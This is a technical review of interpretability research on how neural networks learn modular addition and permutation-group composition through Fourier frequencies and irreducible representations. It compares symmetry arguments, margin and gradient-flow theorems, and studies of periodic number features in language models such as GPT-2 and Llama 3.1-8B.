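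If the frequencies were independent, a split as uneven as 5 to 15 would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and the total is well within the range expected by chance. Thirteen networks would be enough to detect a strong preference for low or high frequencies, but not a mild one. Whole sets of frequencies are much harder to test because two runs would rarely end in the same orbit.

### Addition modulo 118

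For a modulus n that is not prime, multiplication by u is an automorphism only if u and n have no common factor greater than 1. Such a multiplication keeps the greatest common factor of k and n the same, and can turn k into any other frequency that shares it. The frequencies therefore fall into classes, and the argument requires equal probabilities only within each class. Since 118 is 2 × 59, there are three classes of non-trivial irreps. The last two columns show how often members of each class were key irreps in the networks of Chughtai and colleagues.

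| Class | Members | Faithful | Four one-hidden-layer networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd frequencies from 1 to 57 | 29 | yes | 15 | 8 |
| Even frequencies from 2 to 58 | 29 | no | 29 | 6 |
| Sign irrep (k = 59) | 1 | no | 3 | 2 |

The sign irrep differs most clearly from the others. It was key in five of the eight networks, while each odd frequency was key in an average of 0.8 networks and each even frequency in an average of 1.2. An even frequency maps x and x + 59 to the same rotation, so a network with only even frequencies could answer at most half of all pairs correctly. All eight networks had at least one odd frequency.

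The one-hidden-layer networks had almost twice as many even key frequencies as odd ones, and much of the difference seems to come from doubling. Of their 29 even key frequencies, 20 are double another key frequency of the same network, about twice as many as expected by chance. One network, for example, has the pairs 31 and 56, 49 and 20, 1 and 2, 12 and 24, 22 and 44, and 45 and 28. The doubles may come from the kind of double-frequency wave that Yip and colleagues found in individual neurons.

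Modulo 113, doubling is an automorphism, so it cannot favour any frequency over another. Modulo 118, doubling turns odd frequencies into even ones but never the reverse, so it favours even frequencies. In the transformers trained modulo 118, no key frequency was double another, and odd and even key frequencies were about equally common.

The preference for exact cosets that McCracken and colleagues found modulo 66 also suggests that probabilities differ between classes, because the frequencies with exact cosets are those that share a factor with 66. However, for idealised training with squaring neurons on any commutative group, He and colleagues prove that each neuron is equally likely to settle on any non-trivial irrep, which is a stronger result than symmetry alone can give. The counts modulo 66 and 118 do not contradict this result, because they cover whole networks trained under other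 conditions.

### Permutation groups

For a general finite group, an automorphism φ turns an irrep ρ(g) into the irrep ρ(φ(g)), which has the same dimension. This is not always a different irrep. If φ conjugates every element by a fixed element h, the result is

```
ρ(hgh⁻¹)  =  ρ(h) ρ(g) ρ(h)⁻¹
```

which is ρ again in other coordinates. Mathematicians call these automorphisms *inner* and all others *outer*. Only an outer automorphism can exchange two irreps and so force them to be equally likely.

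Every automorphism of S5 is inner, so symmetry does not require any two of its irreps to be equally likely. For example, no automorphism exchanges the standard irrep with its product with the sign, even though they have the same dimension. The standard character is 2 on a swap of two objects, while the other is −2. An automorphism that exchanged them would have to send the ten swaps to another conjugacy class of ten elements of order two, but the only other elements of order two are the 15 permutations made up of two separate swaps. The symmetry argument is therefore compatible with the unequal frequencies of these irreps in trained networks, but it does not predict which should be more common.

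Conjugation by an odd permutation is an outer automorphism of A5, the group of even permutations of five objects. It exchanges the group's two three-dimensional irreps, so these should be equally likely for a network to learn. Both irreps represent A5 as the rotations of an icosahedron, but when a permutation moves all five objects in one cycle, one irrep gives a rotation by 72° and the other a rotation by 144°.

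In the eight A5 networks of Chughtai and colleagues, one representation of the pair was key in seven and the other in six. These nearly equal counts do not test the prediction, because six networks used both representations, one used neither, and only one used a single member of the pair. The symmetry also does not explain why the networks so often learned both.

S6 is the only permutation group S_n with an outer automorphism, which exchanges the 15 swaps with the 15 permutations made up of three disjoint swaps. The standard character of S6 is 3 on a single swap and −1 on a triple swap, so the automorphism pairs the standard irrep with another five-dimensional irrep that has these two values reversed. Multiplying both by the sign character gives a second pair, and the two ten-dimensional irreps form a third. A network should be equally likely to learn either irrep in a pair.

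Chughtai and colleagues list how often the four five-dimensional irreps were key in their S6 networks:

| Name in their tables | Four one-hidden-layer networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 4 | 0 |
| standard-sign | 3 | 0 |
| 5d-a | 2 | 0 |
| 5d-b | 4 | 4 |

They do not define 5d-a and 5d-b for S6, so it is unclear which is the standard irrep's partner. A complete ρ-set circuit needs 36 neurons each for the standard irrep and its partner, but 144 for each of the other two. If networks tend to learn small circuits, as Wu and colleagues suggest, 5d-b is probably the partner.

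Under either pairing, all four transformers learned 5d-b and none learned the irrep paired with it. If the two irreps were equally likely and the runs independent, there would be a one in eight chance that all four transformers learned the same one, so this result is too weak to count against the prediction. If the runs shared a training sample, a consistent preference would also be compatible with the argument.

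Stander and colleagues trained 100 networks on S6, which would provide a better test because each network had its own random training set. The outer automorphism of S6 exchanges the six subgroups that fix one object with six "exceptional" subgroups of the same size, which fix none. Neurons for the two kinds of subgroup should therefore be equally common on average over many runs. Stander and colleagues plot the distribution of neurons over subgroups but do not give the counts.

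In describing the plot, they write that every model has at least a few neurons for subgroups that fix one object, and that models relying mainly on one subgroup generally rely on one of these. If this is true of S6, it conflicts with the symmetry argument, under which exceptional subgroups should dominate just as often. But the description covers S5 and S6 together and may mainly reflect S5, which has no exceptional subgroups of this kind. Counting the two kinds of neuron in the S6 networks would settle the question. A clear imbalance would mean that at least one of the four conditions fails in practice.

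## Theorems on which solution training finds

Symmetry determines which frequencies or irreps must be equally likely, but it doesn't explain how many a network learns or why a neuron learns only one. Some theorists have worked out which network is best by a chosen measure, assuming that training comes close to it. Others have analysed how the weights change during an idealised version of training. Most of their results are for neurons that square their pre-activations. For S5, these results favour quite different irreps from those that ReLU networks learn.

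### The largest margin

A network's *margin* is the right answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer, across all input pairs. Larger weights give larger leads, so margins are comparable only between networks whose weights have the same overall size. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) worked out which networks have the largest margin on group composition. Their networks have one-hot inputs, one hidden layer of squaring neurons and no biases. A 2019 theorem by Colin Wei and colleagues connects maximum margins to training. When the loss includes a penalty on large weights, the margin of the network with the lowest possible loss approaches the maximum as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

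The result depends on how one measures the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues use the *L2,3 norm*, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, where each vector combines a neuron's input and output weights. Doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies its output by eight, so its output grows in proportion to the cube of its length. Replacing one neuron with several smaller copies that together produce the same output therefore leaves the norm unchanged. With the ordinary sum of squares, replacing it with eight such copies would double the total, so that measure would favour a few large neurons. A ReLU neuron's output only quadruples when its weights double, so for ReLU networks the ordinary sum of squares is the measure that stays the same when a neuron is split.

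The proof starts from the fact that the smallest lead cannot exceed the average lead. The average over all input pairs and all wrong answers is a sum with one term per neuron, so each neuron can be optimised separately. For addition modulo p, write û, v̂ and ŵ for the Fourier transforms of a neuron's weights from a, from b and to the candidate c. The neuron then contributes

```
constant · sum over k from 1 to p − 1 of  û(k) · v̂(k) · ŵ(−k)
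```

Each term is the product of three strengths, while the limit on the neuron's size applies to the sum of their squares. If a neuron splits its squared size equally between two frequencies, each term is 2^(−3/2), or about 0.35, of what a single frequency would give, and the two terms add up to only about 0.71 of it. The best neuron therefore uses a single frequency. Its phases must also satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, as in Gromov's hand-written network.

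A network of such neurons reaches the upper bound only if the correct answer's logit exceeds every wrong answer's logit by the same amount on every input pair. As a function of a + b − c, the logit must then have a spike at 0 and be constant elsewhere. A spike contains all frequencies in equal strength, so the network must use them all. With at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the largest possible margin is √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)). Morwani and colleagues prove that every network with this margin consists of single-frequency neurons and uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

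A network can answer correctly without Fourier weights. Morwani and colleagues also describe a network that memorises the table with two neurons per input pair. It gets every pair right, and its weights are spread evenly over all frequencies. It needs 10,082 neurons when the modulus is 71, and its margin is about a sixth of the maximum for the same L2,3 norm.

To compare the theorem with training, Morwani and colleagues trained networks of 500 neurons to add modulo 71. Networks with a squaring activation and an L2,3 penalty approached the predicted margin, and each neuron had almost all of its power in one frequency. In ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty, a neuron usually had around 90% of its power in one frequency. In both kinds of network, the neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies.

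Many trained networks are far from this optimum. The main network of Nanda and colleagues used five of 56 frequencies. With equal weights, those five give a smallest lead of 2.41, while spreading the same total weight over all 56 would give 5.04. The theorem gives a good reason for single-frequency neurons, but its second conclusion, that all frequencies appear, fails for the transformers that first drew attention to the task.

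### The largest margin for other groups

For groups whose irreps can all be written with real matrices, Morwani and colleagues prove a similar theorem with an extra condition. The condition is needed because an unweighted average of the right answer's lead over each wrong answer favours low-dimensional irreps. For an irrep of dimension d, the best neuron of a given size adds an amount proportional to 1/√d to this average. On S5, a network of only sign neurons would have the highest average lead, but its margin would be zero because 59 wrong answers would tie with the right one.

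The proof therefore uses a weighted average. It gives each wrong answer c a weight that depends on the conjugacy class of abc⁻¹, chosen so that the best neurons for all irreps do equally well. The argument works only if all these weights are positive, which requires

```
sum over non-trivial irreps ρ of  d_ρ^1.5 · χ_ρ(g)  <  0      for every g other than the identity
```

S5 meets the condition narrowly. The sum is −1 for a swap and only about −0.3 for a permutation that moves all five objects in one cycle. When the condition holds, each neuron of a largest-margin network uses a single irrep, and every non-trivial irrep appears. For groups that fail it, each neuron still uses a single irrep, but only some of the irreps appear.

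The theorem requires a width of at least twice the sum of d³ over the nontrivial irreps, where d is an irrep's dimension. For S5, this is 1,190 neurons. Morwani and colleagues trained squaring networks with 2,000 neurons on S5 and found that they approached the predicted margin. Higher-dimensional irreps had more neurons, as in the network constructed for the proof. The 50 ReLU networks in the S5 census had 128 neurons each.

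*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti et al., 2024), which He et al. mention, takes a different theoretical approach, starting from invariance instead of optimality. It shows that if a network's output is unchanged by the action of a finite group, its learned weights can be forced to recover the group's Fourier transform.

### How few products a table needs

Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025), in *Learning words in groups*, measured efficiency by the number of neurons required. They also extended the task from the product ab to any *word* in a, b and their inverses, such as aba⁻¹. Small networks learned every word tested, given enough width. For example, on the word aba⁻¹ba²b³ab⁻¹ in a non-commutative group of 32 elements, networks with 64 ReLU neurons trained on half of the table reached a median test accuracy of 99.6% over 20 runs.

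Their explanation treats the operation's table as a three-dimensional array whose entry at (a, b, c) is 1 if c is the correct answer for a and b, and 0 otherwise. The *rank* of the array is the smallest number of terms of the form f(a)·g(b)·u(c) that add up to it. For a group of n elements, the rank is at most n², since one term per input pair is always enough. If each neuron multiplies a number looked up from a by one looked up from b, instead of adding them and applying a nonlinearity, a network with m neurons can represent an array if and only if its rank is at most m. Shutman and colleagues used this variant for most of their analysis.

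Irreps lower the rank because they break the array into blocks. For ordinary multiplication, a block is non-zero only if its functions of a, b and c all come from the same irrep, and each non-zero block amounts to multiplying two d×d matrices. For a word such as aba⁻¹, where a occurs twice, non-zero blocks can combine different irreps. Rules about which irreps appear in the product of two others (*fusion rules*) eliminate many of these combinations.

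Multiplying 2×2 matrices in the usual way takes eight products of entries, but Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that seven are enough. The table of S3 therefore has rank at most 1 + 1 + 7 = 9, compared with 36 if each pair of group elements gets its own term. Shutman and colleagues found that in networks of product neurons, the part for each irrep often used the smallest possible number of neurons, at least in the dimensions where they could verify the minimum.

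In this variant, the networks do multiply irrep matrices, and they use few products to do it. This doesn't settle the dispute over ReLU networks, which can use a smaller circuit. For the 4×4 matrices of the standard irrep of S5, Strassen's method takes 49 products, whereas a complete ρ-set circuit takes 25 ReLU neurons. The ρ-set circuit can be smaller because it only has to rank the right answer first, not reproduce the table exactly.

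### Gradient flow towards a single irrep

A theorem about the best network leaves open whether training finds it. He and colleagues studied training directly, in a network of M squaring neurons with a common scale s:

```
logit(c) = (s/M) · sum over neurons i of  u_i(c) · ( f_i(a) + g_i(b) )²
```

The training data are the full table, and the loss is cross-entropy. In the first stage, s is small and fixed, and each of the lists f, g and u is held at norm 1, so training can change only its direction. In the second stage, the directions are fixed and s grows. Training follows *gradient flow*, which is continuous, whereas real gradient descent takes discrete steps.

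As long as s is small, the network gives all candidates nearly the same probability. The loss is then approximately a constant minus a multiple of the right answer's average lead, the quantity from which Morwani and colleagues also started. Each neuron contributes its own term, so it trains as if the others did not exist. With F, G and U for the group Fourier transforms of its three lists, and * for the conjugate transpose, the neuron climbs an *energy* which is, up to a constant factor,

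```
E = sum over non-trivial irreps ρ of  d_ρ · trace( F(ρ) G(ρ) U(ρ)* )
```

With probability one, this climb leaves a randomly initialized neuron with only one irrep and its conjugate, whose coefficient matrices have rank one (quaternionic irreps aside).

Both parts of the result hold because the energy is cubic and the limit on size is quadratic. Dividing a neuron between two irreps, or between two directions inside one irrep's matrix, lowers the energy, just as dividing it between two frequencies does. An evenly divided neuron can be in equilibrium, but even a tiny imbalance grows.

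The proof classifies all equilibria. Those with negative energy, and those with only the trivial irrep left, are reachable only from starts where f, g and u have exactly equal strength in every irrep, a condition random weights meet with probability zero. Equilibria with several active irreps or a rank above one are *saddle points*, from which at least one direction leads uphill. He and colleagues extend an earlier theorem about gradient descent to show that random weights also have probability zero of leading to a saddle. With probability one, the only equilibria that training can reach from random weights are therefore the rank-one equilibria with positive energy.

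The theorem covers training on the approximate loss in the limit of infinite time. He and colleagues also bound how far training on the true loss can drift from the approximation, but the bound grows exponentially with time, so it is useful only for a limited period. Their result for the second stage further assumes that the right answer already has the highest logit for every pair. Under this assumption, the scale s grows logarithmically and the loss falls towards zero. They prove that the assumption holds for commutative groups of odd order, but they only tested it experimentally for a non-commutative group.

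### False peaks in commutative groups

For commutative groups of odd order, He and colleagues could describe the whole trained network. They used the same weights for both inputs, so f = g in every neuron. In a wide network trained from random weights, the neurons are spread evenly over the non-trivial irreps, and their phases are spread evenly around the circle. Averaging over the phases leaves these logits, up to scale and a constant:

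```
logit(c)  =  2 · [c = ab]  +  [c = a²]  +  [c = b²]
```

Each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the correct answer, 2, gets a score of 2, while 1 (from 3 + 3) and 3 (from 4 + 4) each get a score of 1. The other candidates get 0. He and colleagues call this a "flawed indicator" because an ideal one would have a single peak.

The false peaks at a² and b² come from squaring with shared input weights. As in Gromov's construction, (cos A + cos B)² contains the terms ½cos 2A and ½cos 2B as well as cos(A + B). Because the weights are shared, a and b enter with the same phase φ, and all three terms have phase 2φ. This matches the phase of the output weight, so all three remain after averaging. If the inputs had separate weights with independent phases, the ½cos 2A and ½cos 2B terms would cancel, as they do in Gromov's network.

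The restriction to odd order also matters, because in a group of even order two different elements can have the same square, and their false peaks then add up to the height of the true one. Modulo 6, for example, 1 + 1 and 4 + 4 both equal 2, so for the inputs 1 and 4 the wrong answer 2 would tie with the right answer 5.

### The race between frequencies

A neuron with random weights contains every frequency in roughly equal strength, so small initial differences determine which one it keeps. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes this as a lottery within each neuron. The frequency most likely to win starts out strong and has phases that nearly match. When the phases match, each frequency's strength grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square. A frequency that starts 10% stronger grows about 21% faster, so its lead widens.

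He and colleagues later proved how fast this happens in two simplified cases. If only one frequency is present, its phases align exponentially fast. If all phases start aligned, the frequency that starts strongest always comes to dominate, and the others shrink exponentially relative to it. In a real neuron, both processes happen at once. With random starting weights, every non-trivial frequency is equally likely to be the strongest, which is why the neurons spread evenly over these frequencies.

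If each of 128 neurons converged independently to one of the 56 frequencies modulo 113, the network would typically end up with about 50 of them. Chughtai and colleagues found only 10 to 15 key frequencies in their networks of this width, so frequencies must also compete across the network.

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied this wider competition in networks that add modulo 59. Each input passes through a trainable embedding of 128 numbers, shared by all the neurons, and then through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. With strong weight decay, only three to five of the 29 frequencies remained in the embedding after training.

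For each of ten starting embeddings, Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks with different training samples and different initial values for the other weights. A frequency's survival rate had a correlation of 0.85 with its initial strength. They also changed the strength of one frequency by hand, and it survived nearly every time when it was much stronger than the others and rarely when it was much weaker. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation that initial strength affects survival, but initial strength doesn't fully determine which frequencies survive. In embeddings with two strong frequencies and almost nothing of the rest, the stronger one always survived, but training sometimes replaced the second with a frequency that had started near zero.

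Frequencies whose strength shrank least in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used this early shrinkage and initial strength predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. This accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing whether the test contained equal numbers of frequencies that survived and died. If it didn't, predicting that every frequency dies would be right 83 to 90% of the time.

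When Ding and colleagues removed all but one frequency from the embedding, the network could not learn the task. With two, the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. More frequencies survived training when the modulus or the embedding was larger. A system of linear equations in which each frequency's growth depends on the current strengths of the others fitted the training curves well. In the fit, some pairs of frequencies promoted each other's growth and others suppressed it.

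The shared embedding is a plausible reason for the difference from the theory, because once a frequency is strong there, all neurons can use it more easily. This explanation would also fit McCracken and colleagues' finding that adding a trainable embedding to a one-hidden-layer network reduces the number of frequencies from nearly all to a handful. The theorem by He and colleagues does not cover such networks.

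*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the race between frequencies from statistics of the training data, without assuming that Fourier waves matter. If one knows only a, every answer is equally likely, so the simplest statistics carry no information. But for a fixed a, each b has exactly one answer, and the table that pairs them is a shift by a places. All these shifts commute, so they share the same eigenvectors, which are the Fourier waves. For small weights and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, each frequency in a neuron then evolves independently of the others. With weight decay, a neuron survives only if one of its frequencies starts growing rapidly before the decay has shrunk it, and the first frequency to do so becomes dominant. In experiments with 10% random labels, networks without weight decay fitted all the training data but got no held-out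 pairs right. With moderate decay they generalised and did not fit the random labels, and with the strongest setting they failed to learn.

### Inputs that fix the order of learning

One-hot inputs contain all frequencies equally strongly, so the random initial weights determine which ones the network learns. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs that can contain some frequencies more strongly than others. It encodes the number a by shifting a fixed list x of p numbers, the *template*, by a places. The network has squaring neurons and must output the template shifted by a + b places. One-hot encoding is the special case where the template is a single 1 followed by zeros.

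Kunin and colleagues' theory applies to networks that start from very small weights. During training, the loss stays level for long periods between sudden drops. They approximate this by dividing the neurons into dormant ones, which are too small to affect the output, and active ones. A dormant neuron first turns towards the direction that best matches the remaining error, then grows at a rate set by the quality of the match, which they call the neuron's *utility*. It becomes active when it is large enough to affect the output. The active neurons then adjust together until the loss levels off, and the process repeats.

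For modular addition, a neuron's utility is again a sum over frequencies of products of three Fourier coefficients, now weighted by the template's coefficient at each frequency. Its only local maxima are at the template's strongest frequency, so the dormant neurons align with that frequency. Six active neurons are enough to reproduce that part of the template as well as possible. The error then no longer contains that frequency, and the remaining neurons align with the next strongest.

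The network therefore learns frequencies in order of their strength in the template. The estimated wait for each frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so a frequency half as strong takes about eight times as long, other things being equal. Kunin and colleagues tested the prediction modulo 20, using an 18-neuron network and a template made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the three frequencies in the predicted order, and its neurons divided into groups by frequency, with different phases within each group.

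The derivation assumes that a whole set of neurons activates at once, and no one has proved that real training follows the two-step approximation for modular addition, although the experiment agrees closely with it. According to He and colleagues, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to composing sequences of group elements, again using inputs formed by the group acting on a template, and tracked how the network learns irreps step by step.

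In these results, the order in which the network learns frequencies depends partly on the inputs. The symmetry argument does not cover inputs that affect this order. With one-hot inputs, the theory predicts a tie between frequencies, so it gives no order.

### Irreps of high and low dimension

For non-commutative groups, irreps have different dimensions, and neurons need not be equally likely to learn each one. When He and colleagues trained a wide network on S4, the share of neurons that learned an irrep rose with its dimension. The energy formula at first suggests the opposite, because the highest energy a neuron can reach on a d-dimensional irrep with real matrices is proportional to 1/√d, which is larger for small irreps.

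They attribute this to the starting weights. An irrep of dimension d occupies d² of the n dimensions of the function space, so on average it begins with d²/n of a random list's squared length. On S4, the sign irrep begins with 4% and each three-dimensional irrep with 38%. This advantage outweighs the lower energy that a three-dimensional irrep can eventually reach. The argument is a heuristic that fits the experiment, since the theorem does not give the probability of each irrep.

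For S5, both the starting weights and the largest margin favour irreps that ReLU networks seldom or never learn. The table compares both predictions with the 50 ReLU networks of Chughtai and colleagues. The third column gives each irrep's share of the summed cubes in the L2,3 norm. The formula for the largest margin implies that this share is proportional to d^2.5.

| Irrep of S5 | Share of random starting weights | Share at the largest margin | Key irrep in 50 ReLU networks |
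|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.8% | 0.4% | often |
| Standard | 13% | 12% | often |
| Standard times sign | 13% | 12% | less often |
| Each five-dimensional irrep | 21% | 21% | less often |
| Six-dimensional | 30% | 33% | never |

Part of the conflict arises because the table's last column counts networks in which an irrep is key, while He and colleagues count neurons. The sign irrep was key in most networks but needs very few neurons. In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, only 7 of the 128 neurons used it. This difference in counting does not explain the result for the six-dimensional irrep, which should have the most neurons but had none in any network.

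A second conflict concerns irreps of the same dimension. The energy formula depends on an irrep with real matrices only through its dimension. Exchanging the coefficients of the standard irrep with those of its product with the sign irrep therefore leaves the energy unchanged, and random starting weights are equally likely before and after the exchange. A squaring neuron should then end on either irrep with the same probability, even though no automorphism of S5 exchanges them. This follows from He and colleagues' formula, though they do not state it. In contrast, all twenty of Jeong and colleagues' unrestricted ReLU networks learned the standard irrep.

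S4 would allow a direct test with squaring neurons, because it also has two three-dimensional irreps that differ only by the sign. The histogram for S4 from He and colleagues should have bars of equal height for these two, apart from chance variation. They compare irreps of different dimensions but do not comment on this pair.

The activation function is the most likely cause of the second conflict. In the approximate loss of a squaring neuron, only the product term 2f(a)g(b) matters. Multiplying f, g and u by the sign multiplies this term's contribution to the right answer by sign(a)·sign(b)·sign(ab), which is always 1. A ReLU neuron has no separate product term, and the sign changes which input pairs activate it. A complete ρ-set circuit is four times as large for the product of the standard irrep and the sign as for the standard irrep itself, while the construction of Morwani and colleagues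 uses 128 squaring neurons for either. However, ReLU alone does not explain why networks use so few irreps, because the ReLU networks that Morwani and colleagues trained modulo 71 used all frequencies almost equally.

Layer width probably explains some of the first conflict. In Morwani and colleagues' construction, the six-dimensional irrep's circuit takes 432 neurons, which is too many for a layer of 128. The circuit is also too large for that layer in the ρ-set account. In He and colleagues' approximation, each neuron trains alone, so the neurons never have to share a limited layer.

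The fixed length of the neurons may matter just as much. In ordinary training, neurons can change size, and in the theory of Kunin and colleagues they grow at a rate proportional to utility. For one-hot inputs, utility at first equals the energy, so a fully aligned sign neuron would grow twice as fast as one of equal size for a four-dimensional irrep. The theorem removes this advantage, the only one small irreps have, by keeping every list at length 1. Without that constraint, low-dimensional irreps should tend to appear first, as they usually did in the networks of Chughtai and colleagues.

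Networks trained with cross-entropy may stop before they learn the larger irreps. Kunin and colleagues train on squared error, which reaches zero only if the network reproduces the template exactly. For one-hot outputs, this requires every irrep. Cross-entropy becomes small once the correct answer's logit is far enough above the others, which a single faithful irrep can achieve. After a network learns the standard irrep, little loss remains to drive the growth of others, and weight decay shrinks weights that don't help reduce it.

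Training on part of the table could also change the outcome. In the theory, each neuron settles on an irrep while its weights are still close to random. With only part of the table, the standard irrep can appear long after a network has fitted its training data, as it did in the main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues. The starting weights still have some influence, since the small tilt that Jeong and colleagues gave the initial embeddings changed which four-dimensional irrep won. This is what we would expect from a competition decided by initial strength, except that on S5 the standard irrep has an initial advantage that the squaring theory does not account for.

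None of these studies varied activation, width, weight decay and training-set size one at a time on S5. An experiment could separate most of the explanations by training squaring and ReLU networks with 128 and 2,000 neurons, each on the full multiplication table and on 40% of it. If wide ReLU networks trained on the full table still learned the standard irrep more often than its product with the sign representation, neither small width nor missing data could be the cause of that difference.

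## Periodic number features in language models

Language models trained on text also represent numbers with sines and cosines, although the addition they learn usually has no modulus. The same few periods, such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, appear in models from many developers, but in small networks trained to add modulo a prime, the frequencies vary from run to run because no frequency suits the task better than another. The difference seems to arise mainly because people write numbers in base ten.

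### Fast and slow waves in GPT-2

The first detailed evidence came from Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They further trained GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer language model, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.7% of held-out questions correctly. Each number is a single *token*, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, so the model receives 108 as one symbol rather than three digits.

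Zhou and colleagues converted the output of each layer into scores for all candidate numbers, and took the Fourier transform of those scores, which splits them into waves. The fast waves were strongest at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. These periods correspond to four of the five frequencies of addition modulo 10 (the fifth has period 10/3). The neuron layers also produced strong slow waves. A slow wave gives high scores to all numbers of roughly the right size, and the fast waves separate the answer from its neighbours.

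To test this division of labour, they removed either the slow or the fast waves from the layers' outputs, setting the boundary between slow and fast at a period of about 10.

| Waves removed | From attention | From neuron layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% correct | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's errors also fit this explanation. Without slow waves in the neuron layers, the model was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, it was off by less than 6. The model depends on both kinds of wave, though the filters don't show how it computes these waves from the two inputs.

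The periodic features came from training on text rather than from the addition task. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy without developing these features, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 reached 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when they gave it the text-trained model's number embeddings.

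### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three larger models without further training: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. They approximated each model's internal vector for a number a, from 0 to 99, by a linear combination of these functions:

```
a,   cos(2πa/T),   sin(2πa/T)      for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100
```

The representation is called a generalised helix because a circle combined with a straight line makes a helix. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the Fourier transform. A period of 100 was added partly because numbers are written in base ten, so its inclusion is not an independent discovery.

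They tested the fit by giving GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replacing that number's internal vector with the helix approximation of the correct number's vector. The table shows how much this raised the correct answer's logit at the best layer. It also shows the increase from using the actual vector and from using an approximation built from the nine main directions in which the number vectors vary.

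| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect, while a polynomial with a similar number of terms recovers only 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no effect, so flexibility alone does not explain the fit's success. On the last three tasks, the nine main directions do better than the helix, which suggests that the vectors contain structure the helix does not capture.

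In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When all but 1% of the neurons were held at their average values, the model still completed 80% of the prompts correctly. Replacing the inputs of the remaining 1% with fitted waves preserved about 75% of their performance.

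Kantamneni and Tegmark call the algorithm a Clock, but they could not isolate the step that turns waves in a and waves in b into waves in a + b. They suggest that this step uses trigonometric identities, but accept that the Clock may be one of several methods. In small networks, the Pizza and numerical integration algorithms produce the same waves in other ways. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama 3.1-8B than in the other two models.

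### Months in base ten

Questions about months allow a more direct comparison with the small networks, because counting months is addition modulo 12. Llama 3.1-8B represents the months in its input as points on a circle. If it added by rotating around that circle, its representations of the sums should have periods that divide 12.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 instead. When asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the internal values for the sum from month questions into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. This count includes answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. All six periods divide 100, so features with these periods have the same values for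 14 and 114.

Feucht and colleagues traced the sum to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Accuracy was still 86% when all the other neurons in the layer were disabled instead, and most of the additional errors involved two large numbers. The 28 neurons divide into groups by period, and each group's outputs add up to a vector pointing to the sum's position on that group's circle. How the model converts 14 to February remains unexplained.

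These neurons also differ from the ReLU neurons of the small networks in that each multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, each factor depends on a different one of the two numbers in about 17 of the 28 neurons, so these neurons can directly multiply a function of a by a function of b. On plain addition, both factors depend on both numbers in all 28, so the exact computation is less clear.

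Llama 3.1-8B answers most of these questions correctly without using the frequencies of addition modulo 12 to compute the sum, so a network's features can't be safely inferred from the group that describes its task.

### Digits and lookup tables

Other researchers describe the same kind of computation without trigonometry. *Modular Arithmetic*, by Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), argues that separate groups of neurons compute the units, tens and hundreds. In their example, when the model is solving 347 + 231 = 578, replacing the values of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773 changes the answer to 573.

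Across 200 such pairs of additions, the intervention on Llama 3 8B produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates for the 70B version were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The effects are specific to the chosen digit but far from complete. The groups are also large. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of them. The main experiments excluded sums with carries, where the digits are not independent.

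Baeumel and colleagues also cite work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found one pathway for a sum's rough size and another for its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first pathway puts the answer near 92. The second works like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Combining the two pathways gives 95. When the model had to predict the year 1995, replacing the table entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

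*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes arithmetic in language models to a "bag of heuristics", in which neurons respond to simple patterns and ranges. For example, one neuron raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005", and the paper classifies it as promoting results between 4 and 6.

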